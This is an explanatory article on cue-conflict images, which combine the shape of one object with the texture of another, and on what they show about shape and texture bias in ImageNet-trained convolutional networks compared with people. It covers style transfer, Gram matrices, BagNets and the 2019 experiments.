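# Cue-conflict images as a measure of shape and texture bias in image classifiers

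## Shape, texture and two explanations of how networks recognise objects

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Researchers use such images to test whether shape or texture determines how a person or a computer program names the object. The best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made it by style transfer, which redraws one image with the texture of another. People see a cat, but the first answer from ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

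ResNet-50 also gave 26.4% to indri (a lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, leaving about 0.1% for all other classes, including every kind of cat. A close-up of elephant skin, with no animal outline in it, produced the same three labels in the same order, at 81.4%, 10.3% and 8.2%. The cat's outline therefore seems to have done little more than shift the proportions. The network classified the ordinary photograph of the cat correctly, giving 71.1% to tabby cat, with grey fox a distant second.

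In the years before this experiment, researchers disagreed about whether these networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. The picture illustrates that disagreement, but one example isn't enough to settle it for networks in general.

### What the network computes

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image a label from a fixed list. ResNet-50 is a classifier built as a convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small learned filters at every position of the image, layer after layer. Filters in the first layers respond to very small regions. Each later layer works on the output of the layer before it, so its filters draw on a larger area, and the deep layers could in principle relate distant parts of the image. Baker and colleagues (2018) describe the architecture this way in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, but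 they doubt that networks make much use of this capacity.

The last layer outputs one score per category. Most of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and their categories are its 1,000 classes. Some classes are narrow, with separate ones for tabby cat and Siamese cat. The network converts its scores into percentages that add up to 100, and its answer is the class with the highest percentage. Researchers often quote "top-5 accuracy", the share of images for which the right class is among the five with the highest scores.

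Instead of being designed by hand, the filters are adjusted during training, photograph by photograph, until the network's labels mostly agree with ImageNet's. Training supplies the right label for each photograph but doesn't specify which property of the photograph the network should use, so the network can learn to use any property that predicts the label.

### What counts as shape and what counts as texture

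Geirhos and colleagues use "cue" for a property of the pictured object, such as its colour or shape, and reserve "feature" for what a network has learned. They define shape as all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline, such as the line where a cat's foreleg crosses its chest. They use "silhouette" for the outline alone, which is the object's bounding contour in two dimensions.

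Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", meaning that the mix of colours and edge directions inside a window stays about the same wherever in the region the window is placed. Fur and elephant skin fit this definition. A single bottle does not, because its neck looks nothing like its base, but many bottles side by side do, because the necks and bases average out over a large enough window. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as "things" becoming "stuff", a phrase borrowed from earlier work on texture. Man-made objects often have no distinctive surface, so the texture images for those categories typically showed many copies of the object.

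Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) define texture more loosely in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They include natural textures such as dog fur, small units that repeat across space, and noise on the surface of the image.

Shape needs to be divided further into global and local shape. In the 1970s, the psychologist David Navon introduced figures such as a large H made up of small S's. The H is a global shape, the overall arrangement of the parts. Each S is a local shape, a contour visible within a small region. By the definition above, the mass of S's is also a texture. Hermann and colleagues like these figures as test material because the large and small letters come from the same alphabet and differ only in scale, whereas fur and a cat's outline differ in nearly every respect.

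Local features such as beaks, eyes and wheels are also shapes. If a network can identify a flamingo from a small patch containing the beak, it doesn't need the bird's overall shape, but it hasn't used texture either. Much of the older evidence for texture does not separate texture from local shape.

### The explanation from shape

For most of the 2010s, the usual account of CNNs was that they build up objects from parts. Early layers detect edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and late layers combine those parts into a car. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and trace it to two reviews from 2015. In one, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton described middle layers that recognise parts of familiar objects and later layers that detect objects "as combinations of these parts". In the other, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte wrote that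 networks acquire complex knowledge of the shapes associated with each category. Visualisations of late layers often showed object parts, which supported the hypothesis. So did an analogy with human vision, since people recognise objects mainly by shape and CNNs predicted activity in the brain's object-recognition areas better than any other model.

The most thorough experiments on this side are in Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They asked three CNNs to name drawings of 61 common objects, each in colour, greyscale and solid black silhouette. Thirty people did the same, ten per version, after seeing each drawing for a tenth of a second. The networks named about 80–90% of the colour drawings correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15% on greyscale drawings and by a further 30% on silhouettes. This was still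 far above chance, even though the networks had been trained on photographs, and people also did worst on silhouettes.

A second experiment used nine invented shapes that combined three overall proportions (tall, square and wide) with three kinds of contour, called spiky, smoothie and cubie. People judge such shapes as similar when the contours match and largely disregard the proportions. The networks' output layers also grouped the shapes by contour, while simple models that compare images more or less pixel by pixel grouped them by proportions. In a third test, deep networks responded more strongly to changes that people also find conspicuous, such as parallel edges turning into converging ones, than to changes of equal physical size that people find minor. The exception was that the networks tended not to treat straight and curved main axes as very distinct, although people reliably notice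 when an object's straight axis becomes curved.

These results are good evidence that CNNs carry information about shape and can use it when no other cues are available. The experiments did not address how much CNNs use shape when fur or feathers are also visible. The networks also misclassified quite a few silhouettes that people recognised perfectly, in one case labelling a lion as "whistle".

Child psychology provided separate support. In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds a wooden object with an unfamiliar shape and told them, "This is a dax." They then showed the children other objects that matched the first in shape, size or texture, and asked whether each was a dax. According to Smith and Pereira (2009), in *Shape, Action, Symbolic Play, and Words*, the children extended the name to objects of the same shape, even at 100 times the size,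 but not to objects of a different shape. In another version, children and adults chose between two objects. *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, by van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), reports that the dax was U-shaped and about 5 cm wide, and that the texture variants were made of cloth-covered wood and plain sponge. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills repeated the test with a Border Collie named Gable, who extended the name to objects of similar size after ten minutes' acquaintance with the original, and tended to extend it to objects of similar texture after 39 days. Learning names for things did not by itself produce a preference for shape, at least in this dog.

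Psychologists call the children's tendency the shape bias. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility and a unifying explanation*, reviewed thirty years of work on it and judged it robust, though its strength varies with the task, the child's vocabulary and the language the child is learning. The bias concerns a child's first guess about a new word. Both children and adults rely on shape more for unfamiliar categories than for ones they know well. Around their first birthday, children recognise things largely by distinctive parts such as duck bills and cat whiskers, which are local shapes. Yee, Jones and Smith (2012), in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, point out that the standard task uses very simple objects and exact matches. It measures which property a child attends to, and requires little skill at perceiving shape.

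Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted the children's task for CNNs in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*. Each trial used a picture of a probe object, a picture of an object with the same shape but a different colour, and a picture of an object with the same colour but a different shape. When the probe was a silver tuning fork, for example, the other two were a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo. The experimenters ran all three pictures through Inception, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and recorded the activity just before the output layer. They then gave the probe the label of the picture whose activity was closer to the probe's. This was the shape match in 68% of cases with photographs of the psychologists' own test objects, and in 97% with pictures from the web.

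They also trained fifteen copies of Inception that differed only in their random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their shape scores on the psychologists' objects varied around an average of 63%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. These scores had no detectable relation to accuracy.

This evidence supports the shape hypothesis less strongly than the percentages suggest, because the only alternative to shape was colour, not texture. Even the result against colour was in some dispute; Geirhos and colleagues mention contrary evidence that Hosseini and colleagues published in 2018.

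### The explanation from texture

The opposing evidence began with a method for describing texture inside a CNN. A layer of the network consists of channels, each of which holds the response of one filter at every position in the image. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, took every pair of channels, multiplied their responses position by position, and added up the products:

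$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im} F_{jm}$$

Here *F* stands for the responses, *i* and *j* for the two channels and *m* for the position. A high value means the two filters tend to respond strongly in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the resulting table, called a Gram matrix, records which filters respond together but not where. Researchers still use it as a statistical description of texture, for instance in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026).

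Gatys and colleagues then tried to classify the objects in ImageNet from the Gram matrix alone. They trained a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of its inputs, on the matrices from the network's final pooling layer. It reached 87.7%, close to the full network. Apparently, the network's late features were enough to identify objects without information about where in the image they occurred. However, filters that deep in a network draw on a large part of the image, so a single response may already reflect a whole head or wheel. The Gram matrix discards the arrangement of these responses but keeps whatever shape each one captured.

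The same statistics can be used to scramble a picture, by generating a new image with the Gram matrices of the old one, which keeps the local detail but loses the layout. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, report that VGG-16, a CNN from 2014, scored 90.1% on the original images and 79.4% on scrambled ones, which people found much harder. This gap between networks and people is a little less striking than it looks, because the scrambling preserves statistics of a CNN's own features and so tends to keep what such a network computes. Brendel and Bethge also could not extend the result to newer designs such as ResNet, for which this way of generating textures does not work.

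Their main contribution was the BagNet, a network that has no access to global shape. It is a ResNet-50 in which one-pixel-wide filters replace most of the three-pixel-wide ones, so that each unit receives input from only a small square patch of the image. The network calculates how much evidence each patch provides for each of the 1,000 classes, averages the results over all patches, and chooses the class with the highest average. The position of a patch makes no difference. An image containing only five loose wheels would therefore give a BagNet stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle, which has only two wheels.

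BagNets, which classify images from small patches, are more accurate than one would expect. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 1/46 of the area of the standard 224 by 224 input, they reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. With 17 by 17 pixels they reached 80.5%, level with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Geirhos and colleagues give a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% for patches of 9 by 9 pixels, about 1/600 of the image, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

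BagNets prove that a classifier can reach fairly high accuracy on ImageNet without global shape, but not that it does so by using texture. Brendel and Bethge found that the patches that counted most showed beaks for flamingos and the place where the suit meets the neck for grooms. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Some of these features are local shapes, and the fingers are not part of the fish.

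Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary CNNs work like BagNets by blanking out several well-separated patches of an image. In a BagNet, blanking out the patches together lowers a class score by exactly the sum of the drops from blanking out each one alone. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks departed from it further, which suggests that they combined information across the image to some degree. Brendel and Bethge concluded that many networks follow a strategy similar to that of BagNets "at least in part".

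Geirhos and colleagues combined these findings with a 2016 report that CNNs do poorly on sketches, which have contours but no texture. They proposed that textures matter more than global shapes for object recognition in CNNs, and called this the texture hypothesis.

### Why ordinary photographs cannot decide

By 2018 both sides had experimental evidence, and the results did not really contradict each other. A network may carry a good deal of information about shape, as Kubilius and colleagues found, and still classify most images by texture. Geirhos and colleagues saw a problem with testing this by removing one cue. Silhouettes and sketches look unlike anything in ImageNet, and CNNs tend to do badly on unfamiliar kinds of image, so a network that fails on a sketch may depend on the missing texture or may fail only because the image is unfamiliar.

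Even high accuracy on normal photographs does not show whether a network recognises objects by shape or by texture. A photograph of a cat contains both a cat's outline and its fur, so a network that relies on either one can answer "tabby cat".

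## How a cue-conflict image is made

To find out which cue a network follows, an experimenter needs images that look roughly like photographs but combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. Geirhos and colleagues made theirs by style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge developed for art and described in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Their main example is a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen, redrawn in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*, Munch's *The Scream* and other paintings. In an earlier version, *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), they suggested using the method to make images for vision experiments, because it let them vary what an image shows independently of how it looks. Bethge later co-authored the cue-conflict study.

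### Content loss and style loss

The method starts from two images. The content image provides the objects and their layout (the cat), and the style image provides the surface (the elephant skin). A third image starts as random noise and gradually turns into the result. All three pass through VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN trained to recognise objects. Style transfer uses its 16 convolutional layers and 5 pooling layers, which shrink the grid of responses by merging neighbouring positions. It leaves out the final layers, which produce the class scores. The filters of VGG-19 stay fixed, and only the pixels of the third image change.

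Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid that holds the filter's response at every position. Layer *l* has $N_l$ filters, each map has $M_l$ positions, and $F^l_{ik}$ is the response of filter *i* at position *k*. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Geirhos and colleagues used, the first layer has 64 maps with 50,176 positions each, and the last convolutional layers have 512 maps with 196 positions each.

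For the content, the program stores the responses to the content image in a single layer. Gatys and colleagues chose the second layer of the network's fourth block, known as conv4_2. If *P* stands for the stored responses and *F* for the responses to the new image, the content loss is

$$L_{content} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}\left(F^l_{ik}-P^l_{ik}\right)^2$$

The content loss compares filter responses to the cat photograph and the new image, position by position. If a filter responded strongly to an ear at the top left of the photograph, the loss is low only when the same filter responds about as strongly at the top left of the new image.

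The result depends heavily on which layer of VGG-19 is used to match the content. When Gatys and colleagues used an early layer, conv2_2, the image kept so much of the photograph's fine detail that the painting's texture seemed merely blended over it. When they used conv4_2, the photograph's edges and colours changed to suit the painting, but the buildings remained recognisable. Content in this sense means the information about an image that a fairly deep layer of the network retains.

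For the style, the program computes the Gram matrix, the table of summed products from the previous section, in five layers. These are the first of each block, and they run from very fine detail to fairly large structures. With *A* for the Gram matrices of the style image and *G* for those of the new image, the style loss is

$$L_{style} = \sum_l w_l \, \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\right)^2$$

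The fraction corrects for the size of the layer, and each of the five layers has the weight $w_l = 1/5$. The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L_{total} = \alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style}$$

At each step the program computes this total, then works backwards through VGG-19 to calculate how the total would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. It shifts all the pixels in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. Training a network uses the same calculation, but changes the filters instead of the images. For pictures of about 512 by 512 pixels, the process could take up to an hour on a graphics processor of the time. Each new noise pattern leads to a slightly different picture, so the same two source images can yield any number of results.

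Gatys and colleagues point out that usually no image matches both the content and the style perfectly. The result is therefore a compromise, and a higher ratio of α to β favors the content. They mostly used ratios between 0.0005 and 0.005. At 0.0001 the photograph was barely visible, and at 0.1 it was clear but showed little of the painting's style. They recommend adjusting the ratio for each pair of images until the result looks good.

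Such adjustment is harmless in art but a problem in a test meant to present two conflicting cues at equal strength. Geirhos and colleagues generated their images automatically from randomly paired sources and do not state the ratio in their description of the set. Even a constant ratio would not make the cues equally strong, because a bold pattern can hide a thin outline that would stay visible under a faint pattern. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a keyboard with elephant texture that is no longer recognisable as a keyboard.

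### Why the Gram matrix stands for texture

A small example shows what the Gram matrix keeps and what it discards. Take a layer with two filters and four positions. Suppose the first filter responds to dark creases and the second to a grey surface, and that a patch of elephant skin produces these responses, with one row per filter and one column per position:

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

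The entry for the first filter with itself is 2² + 0² + 1² + 3² = 14. For the second filter with itself it is 1² + 0² + 2² + 0² = 5. For the two together it is 2·1 + 0·0 + 1·2 + 3·0 = 4. The Gram matrix is therefore

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now shuffle the positions, so that the fourth column comes first, followed by the third, the first and the second:

$$F' = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

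Each sum adds the same four products in a different order (0 + 2 + 2 + 0 for the two filters together), so the sums are still 14, 5 and 4. The style loss between the two arrangements is therefore zero. The content loss, which compares the arrangements position by position, is 9.

The style loss stayed at zero because both rows moved together. If only the second filter's responses change places, to 0, 1, 0, 2, the entry for the pair rises from 4 to 6 and the style loss is no longer zero, even though each filter on its own responds as much as before. The Gram matrix records that creases and grey tend to occur in the same spots, but not where those spots are.

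*Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* argues that a description of texture must ignore position, because a texture is by definition the same all over. Such a description cannot specify the outline of a cat, which consists of edges in particular places.

In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) treated the list of all filter responses at one position as a single draw from a distribution, so a layer with 14 by 14 positions gives 196 draws. By expanding the squares in the style loss, they proved that in each layer it equals, apart from a constant factor, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistical measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. This is the average similarity among draws from the new image, plus the average similarity among draws from the style image, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets, where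 the similarity of two draws is the square of their dot product. The calculation does not use the draws' positions. On this account, style transfer gives the new image the same mixture of local features as the style image.

The Gram matrix is one of several workable summaries of texture, and an experimenter who picked another would get somewhat different images. Li and colleagues got pictures of comparable quality with a simpler measure of similarity, the plain dot product. Matching only the mean and standard deviation of each filter's responses also worked, though the various methods produced visibly different strokes and grain. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys and colleagues cut their description from about 852,000 numbers to about 10,000 with little effect on how the textures looked.

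Discarding position does not discard all shape, because a single response in a deep layer can reflect a whole part of an object. When Gatys and colleagues applied their texture method to an ordinary ImageNet photograph, larger pieces stayed intact as they matched more layers. If the "texture" is a photograph of many clocks, the Gram matrices of the deeper layers can preserve something like a clock face. One of the main criticisms of cue-conflict images is that shape leaks into the texture cue in this way.

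The Gram matrix can even retain some information about position. One of the source textures had a yellow box in its lower left corner, and the synthesised textures also had one towards the lower left. Gatys and colleagues traced this to filters that respond only along the borders of an image, probably because VGG-19 surrounds its input with zeros. The effect is minor, but it shows that the network's features determine what the Gram matrix can represent.

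### The 1,280 images

Geirhos and colleagues used 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six other objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). They took the list from their earlier work comparing people and networks on distorted images. Kim and colleagues consider it a poor list for studying texture. Many of the objects have large, rigid and distinctive outlines, which makes them easy to recognise in a degraded picture, but their surfaces do little to identify them. Boats and cars, for instance, are both largely plain metal, and only the animals have fur, feathers or distinctive skin.

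For the shapes, the researchers collected 160 colour photographs, ten per category, each showing a single object on a white background. They found most of them by searching the web for the category's name plus "white background". When that didn't produce enough, they used photographs from ImageNet's validation set and whitened the background by hand if necessary. A plain background improves style transfer, because a busy one would become part of the content.

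For the textures, they collected 48 images, three per category. Animals were easy because a close-up of fur or skin fills the frame. For man-made categories, they used pictures of repeated objects, including one of liquor bottles and one of clocks on sale in a Hong Kong shop. The underlying texture model is weakest on regular man-made patterns. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* mentions visible failures on brick walls, and rows of keys on a keyboard may well be similarly difficult.

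The 160 photographs and 48 textures could be paired in 7,680 ways, too many to show to one person. The researchers therefore made five images for each of the 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, choosing the photographs and textures at random. A participant could view the resulting 1,280 images in 47 minutes.

In 80 of these images, five for each category, the shape and texture come from the same category, as when a bicycle photograph takes on a bicycle texture. Participants and networks classified these too, but the researchers left them out of the analysis because they contain no conflict. In the remaining 1,200 images, each category provides the shape in 75 and the texture in another 75.

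The 1,200 images are less varied than their number suggests, because each photograph appears in seven or eight of them on average, and each texture in 25. Kim and colleagues note that some sources recur more often than others. If one of the three oven textures is hard to recognise, that affects about 25 images. Results for each texture category depend on only three texture pictures, so differences between categories are less reliable than the overall average.

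Geirhos and colleagues also made control images by filling the silhouettes of objects with texture, without style transfer. For Stylized-ImageNet, a training set, they used a faster technique called AdaIN, partly to avoid training and testing networks on images made by the same process.

### How the four networks determined the source images

Before combining any images, Geirhos and colleagues ran the photographs and textures through the four networks they meant to test: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They replaced any image that at least one network misclassified.

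To make the results interpretable, the researchers merged only source images that the network had classified correctly on their own. Suppose a network cannot recognise a picture of bear fur even when nothing else is in view. If it then fails to answer "bear" for a cat with that fur, the experimenter cannot infer whether it relies more on shape or on texture. The same problem arises if the network misclassifies the original photograph of a chair.

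The precaution is sensible, but it treats the two cues differently. A texture image contains little besides texture (and, for man-made objects, local shape), so a correct answer shows that the network can identify the category from that content alone. An object photograph contains both cues, so a network that correctly classifies a cat photograph may have relied on the fur and may be unable to identify the cat from its shape alone. An equivalent check on the shapes would have used silhouettes or outlines, on which the networks did much worse. The set therefore combines textures known to be sufficient for these four networks with shapes that may not be, which could raise the share of texture answers. Measuring the size of this effect would require building a second set under a different rule.

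Defenders of the rule could reasonably reply that a test should not screen out a network's inability to use shape by itself, because the texture hypothesis predicts it. But a texture answer can then have two causes. The network may be able to use both cues and favour texture, or it may be unable to use the shape.

The rule also makes the selection of images depend on four networks that were all at least three years old when the study appeared. Researchers have since run many newer models on the same 1,200 images, although those models were not used in the selection. A newer model may misclassify some of the 48 textures even on their own. It would then give fewer texture answers and could appear more biased towards shape than it is. Running the new model on the source images first would reveal this.

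Finally, the check covered the source images but not the finished ones. Style transfer can obscure a cue that was clear in the original, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of such images, the participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

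### Shape and texture as features of a CNN

In practice, the shape of a cue-conflict image is what the responses in conv4_2 preserve, and its texture is what five Gram matrices preserve. The procedure does not use the definitions of shape and texture that Geirhos and colleagues give. Kim and colleagues object that both cues depend on a model's internal features instead of on human perception.

Neither loss includes information about where the object ends, so the elephant skin spreads over the white background as well as the cat. The texture image's colour is transferred too, because the network's filters respond to colour and the Gram matrices include those responses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) list both effects among their objections to the test. A cat with elephant texture is also a grey cat on a wrinkled grey background,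 so the colour and the background may each contribute to an answer of "elephant".

The test may also be partly circular, since a CNN trained to recognise objects defines the texture and other CNNs trained to recognise objects then respond to it. VGG-16 is even a close relative of VGG-19, with three fewer layers. Two results from 2016 make this less of a concern. Gatys and colleagues had reported that texture synthesis failed when they gave VGG random filters. But *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) describes successful style transfer with an untrained VGG, and *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports convincing textures from a network with a single layer. So a Gram matrix can capture texture even if the network was never trained on ImageNet's categories. The deeper Gram matrices of a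 trained network may still give more weight to patterns that help tell those categories apart, and the cue-conflict images were, as far as the published description shows, made by the standard method with a trained network.

The most direct evidence on how well Gram matrices agree with human perception of texture is mixed. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* reports a test with 5,640 texture images that people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped", "blotchy" and "woven". The researchers computed Gram matrices in five layers of each of twelve CNNs, including VGG-19, and used a clustering program to divide the images into 47 groups by the similarity of their matrices. They then measured how much information an image's group gave about its human label. A perfect match would have given about 5.5 bits, and the best layer of the best network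 gave about 2.7.

This is a demanding test, because the program had to recover verbal categories without labels, and people may call two quite different surfaces "blotchy". Style transfer requires only that two images with nearly the same Gram matrices look alike to people, and there is better evidence for this. Gatys and colleagues judged many of their synthetic textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, and Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Wallis and colleagues in which textures from a CNN-based model closely matched the originals in appearance to human observers. Those experiments matched texture alone, however. Making a cue-conflict image involves a trade-off between matching the Gram matrices and reducing the content loss, so the resulting texture only approximates the elephant skin that the four networks had classified correctly.

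## The 2019 experiment with people and networks

To compare people and networks fairly, Geirhos and colleagues had both choose from the same 16 categories. They also gave people very little time with each image, because a CNN runs through an image once, from the first layer to the last, whereas a person can keep looking and reconsider.

### One trial

Each trial began with a square, shown for 300 milliseconds, that marked where to look. The image then appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of pink noise, a random pattern in which coarse variation is stronger than fine variation. The noise interrupts the processing of the image. It was meant to limit feedback from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones, because the four CNNs have no feedback. Finally, a grid of 16 icons appeared, one for each category, and participants had 1,500 milliseconds to click on one.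 They could change their answer within that time, and only the last click counted.

The 2019 version of the study gives the image's duration as 300 milliseconds in the main text and 200 in the appendix. The appendix must be right. It gives a trial length of 2,200 milliseconds, the sum of 300, 200, 200 and 1,500, and 1,280 trials of that length take the stated 47 minutes. If each trial were 100 milliseconds longer, the session would have taken 49 minutes. Geirhos and colleagues changed the main text to 200 milliseconds in a revised version of November 2022.

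Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, mention earlier work suggesting that texture plays the main role when people have to recognise objects extremely fast. If that is right, the short display time in the 2019 experiment may have reduced rather than increased people's shape bias.

Participants sat in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest and viewed images less than 6 cm wide on a screen 107 cm away. Beforehand, they named all 16 categories on the response screen and practised on 320 ordinary photographs. After a wrong answer in practice, they heard a low beep and saw the correct icon light up. They then saw one example of a conflict image to make the test images less surprising.

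In the main experiment, participants were told to click on "the object category that you see in the presented image" and to guess if unsure. Geirhos and colleagues also told them that there was no right or wrong answer and that the study was interested in their subjective impression. They call this wording entirely neutral between shape and texture, and it mentions neither. But people asked which object is in a picture may well answer with what the picture depicts rather than what the thing seems to be made of, as when they call a marble statue of a cat a cat. Nothing in a network's training on ImageNet makes that distinction.

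Nine experiments tested 97 people aged 18 to 37, and nobody took part in more than one. Ten of them, aged 20 to 29, did the main conflict experiment. This is a small group, but each person judged every image, which gave 12,000 trials in which the cues actually conflicted. Another 20 people saw the same images under different instructions, 32 saw silhouettes filled with texture, and the remaining 35 saw images without any conflict.

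The networks received the same images. The researchers translated the networks' answers from ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the 16 categories, so "tabby cat", for example, became "cat".

### Images without a conflict

Five of the nine experiments used images without conflicting cues. One set was the 160 object photographs on white backgrounds, and another was the same photographs in greyscale. For the silhouettes, the researchers filled each object with black. They used a program for most of this, then checked every picture by hand to make sure that, for example, car wheels were filled in and doughnut holes were not. For the edge images, they blurred the greyscale photographs slightly and ran a standard edge detector over them, which left thin lines wherever the brightness changed sharply. The last set was the 48 texture images.

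The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would yield about 6%.

| Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edges | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Textures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The networks scored perfectly on photographs and textures only because the researchers had selected images that the networks classified correctly. They did not screen the images against participants' answers in the same way, and participants misidentified about one texture in ten. The textures were therefore somewhat easier for the networks than for the participants, even without a conflicting shape.

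Removing colour barely affected how well people or networks recognised the objects. So the networks can recognise an object without colour when its shape and texture are both present. Colour could still affect the results on the conflict images.

The networks did far worse than people on silhouettes and edges. They may have failed only because the images were unfamiliar, since a solid black figure or a few thin lines on white look unlike the photographs in ImageNet. The low scores therefore don't establish that the networks are poor at using shape, and Geirhos and colleagues did not base their conclusion on these experiments.

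The scores suggest that unfamiliarity was a large part of the networks' problem. An edge image contains most of an object's outline and many of its inner contours. It shows the keys of a keyboard, for example, while the silhouette is little more than a rectangle. So people did better on edges than on silhouettes, but all four networks did worse, and ResNet-50 fell from 54% to 18%. If missing texture had been the networks' only difficulty, the extra contours should have helped them, or at least done no harm.

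The two tests also rank the networks differently. ResNet-50 scored highest of the four on silhouettes and lowest on edges, and AlexNet did the opposite. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with the textures of random paintings, its score rose to 49% on edges but fell to 44% on silhouettes. If both tests measured how well a network uses shape, one would expect the scores to rise or fall together.

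The conflict images were meant to avoid this problem. Like photographs, they have colour and detail throughout, and each contains some evidence for two different answers. They are still fairly strange, since no photograph in ImageNet is likely to show a cat made of elephant skin in front of a wall of elephant skin. But if the strangeness were only confusing a network, its mistakes should be scattered, and it should not consistently answer "elephant" when the texture is elephant skin. Whether the answers follow shape or texture is therefore informative even if the images are strange.

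### The answers to the conflict images

Shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. The calculation leaves out any other answer, such as "dog".

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, which means they gave about 23 shape answers for every texture answer. Shape bias was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50 gave about three and a half texture answers for every shape answer.

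All four networks favored texture, but to quite different degrees. VGG-16 gave nearly five texture answers for each shape answer, while AlexNet gave only one and a third. AlexNet does not ignore shape, and the texture hypothesis does not require it to. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which had the highest shape bias, were also the best two networks on the edge images, but the ranking on silhouettes did not match the ranking on shape bias. With only four networks, this pattern could easily be chance.

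Geirhos and colleagues checked whether the result depended on the choice of networks. They ran the images through ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers as ResNet-50, the very wide DenseNet-121 and the very compact SqueezeNet. All three also gave mostly texture answers, so the bias was not limited to networks of one size.

They also compared two copies of ResNet-101, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Open Images, another large collection of labelled photographs. Open Images has labels for 15 of the 16 categories, and the researchers used its "computer keyboard" label for the remaining one, "keyboard". Both networks had a similar texture bias, so a quirk of ImageNet's photographs or class list is unlikely to be the cause. The bias could still come from something the two collections share, such as the task of attaching labels to still photographs.

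The percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, which were common because many of the images were hard to recognise. The human score of 95.9% therefore does not mean that people named the shape in 95.9% of the images. A participant who named the shape in 750 images, the texture in 32 and something else in the other 418 would have the same score. Geirhos and colleagues show the share of matching answers in small bar charts beside the main results.

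### Answering by shape or by texture on request

The human result could mean that people saw both cues and chose the shape. It could also mean that they hardly noticed the texture or could not identify it. To find out more, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the experiment with two new groups of ten people. They told one group to ignore the textures and click on the shape category, and the other to do the opposite.

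The group with the shape instruction gave almost exactly the same answers as the group with the neutral instruction, and its median reaction time was 827 milliseconds against 828. The group with the texture instruction was slower, at 942 milliseconds, and still had a substantial shape bias even though it was told to ignore shape.

Geirhos and colleagues infer from the first group that people use shape by default, and from the second that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape even when they try. The inference about the default seems right, because if the neutral instruction had left people undecided between the cues, an explicit request for shape should have changed at least some of their answers.

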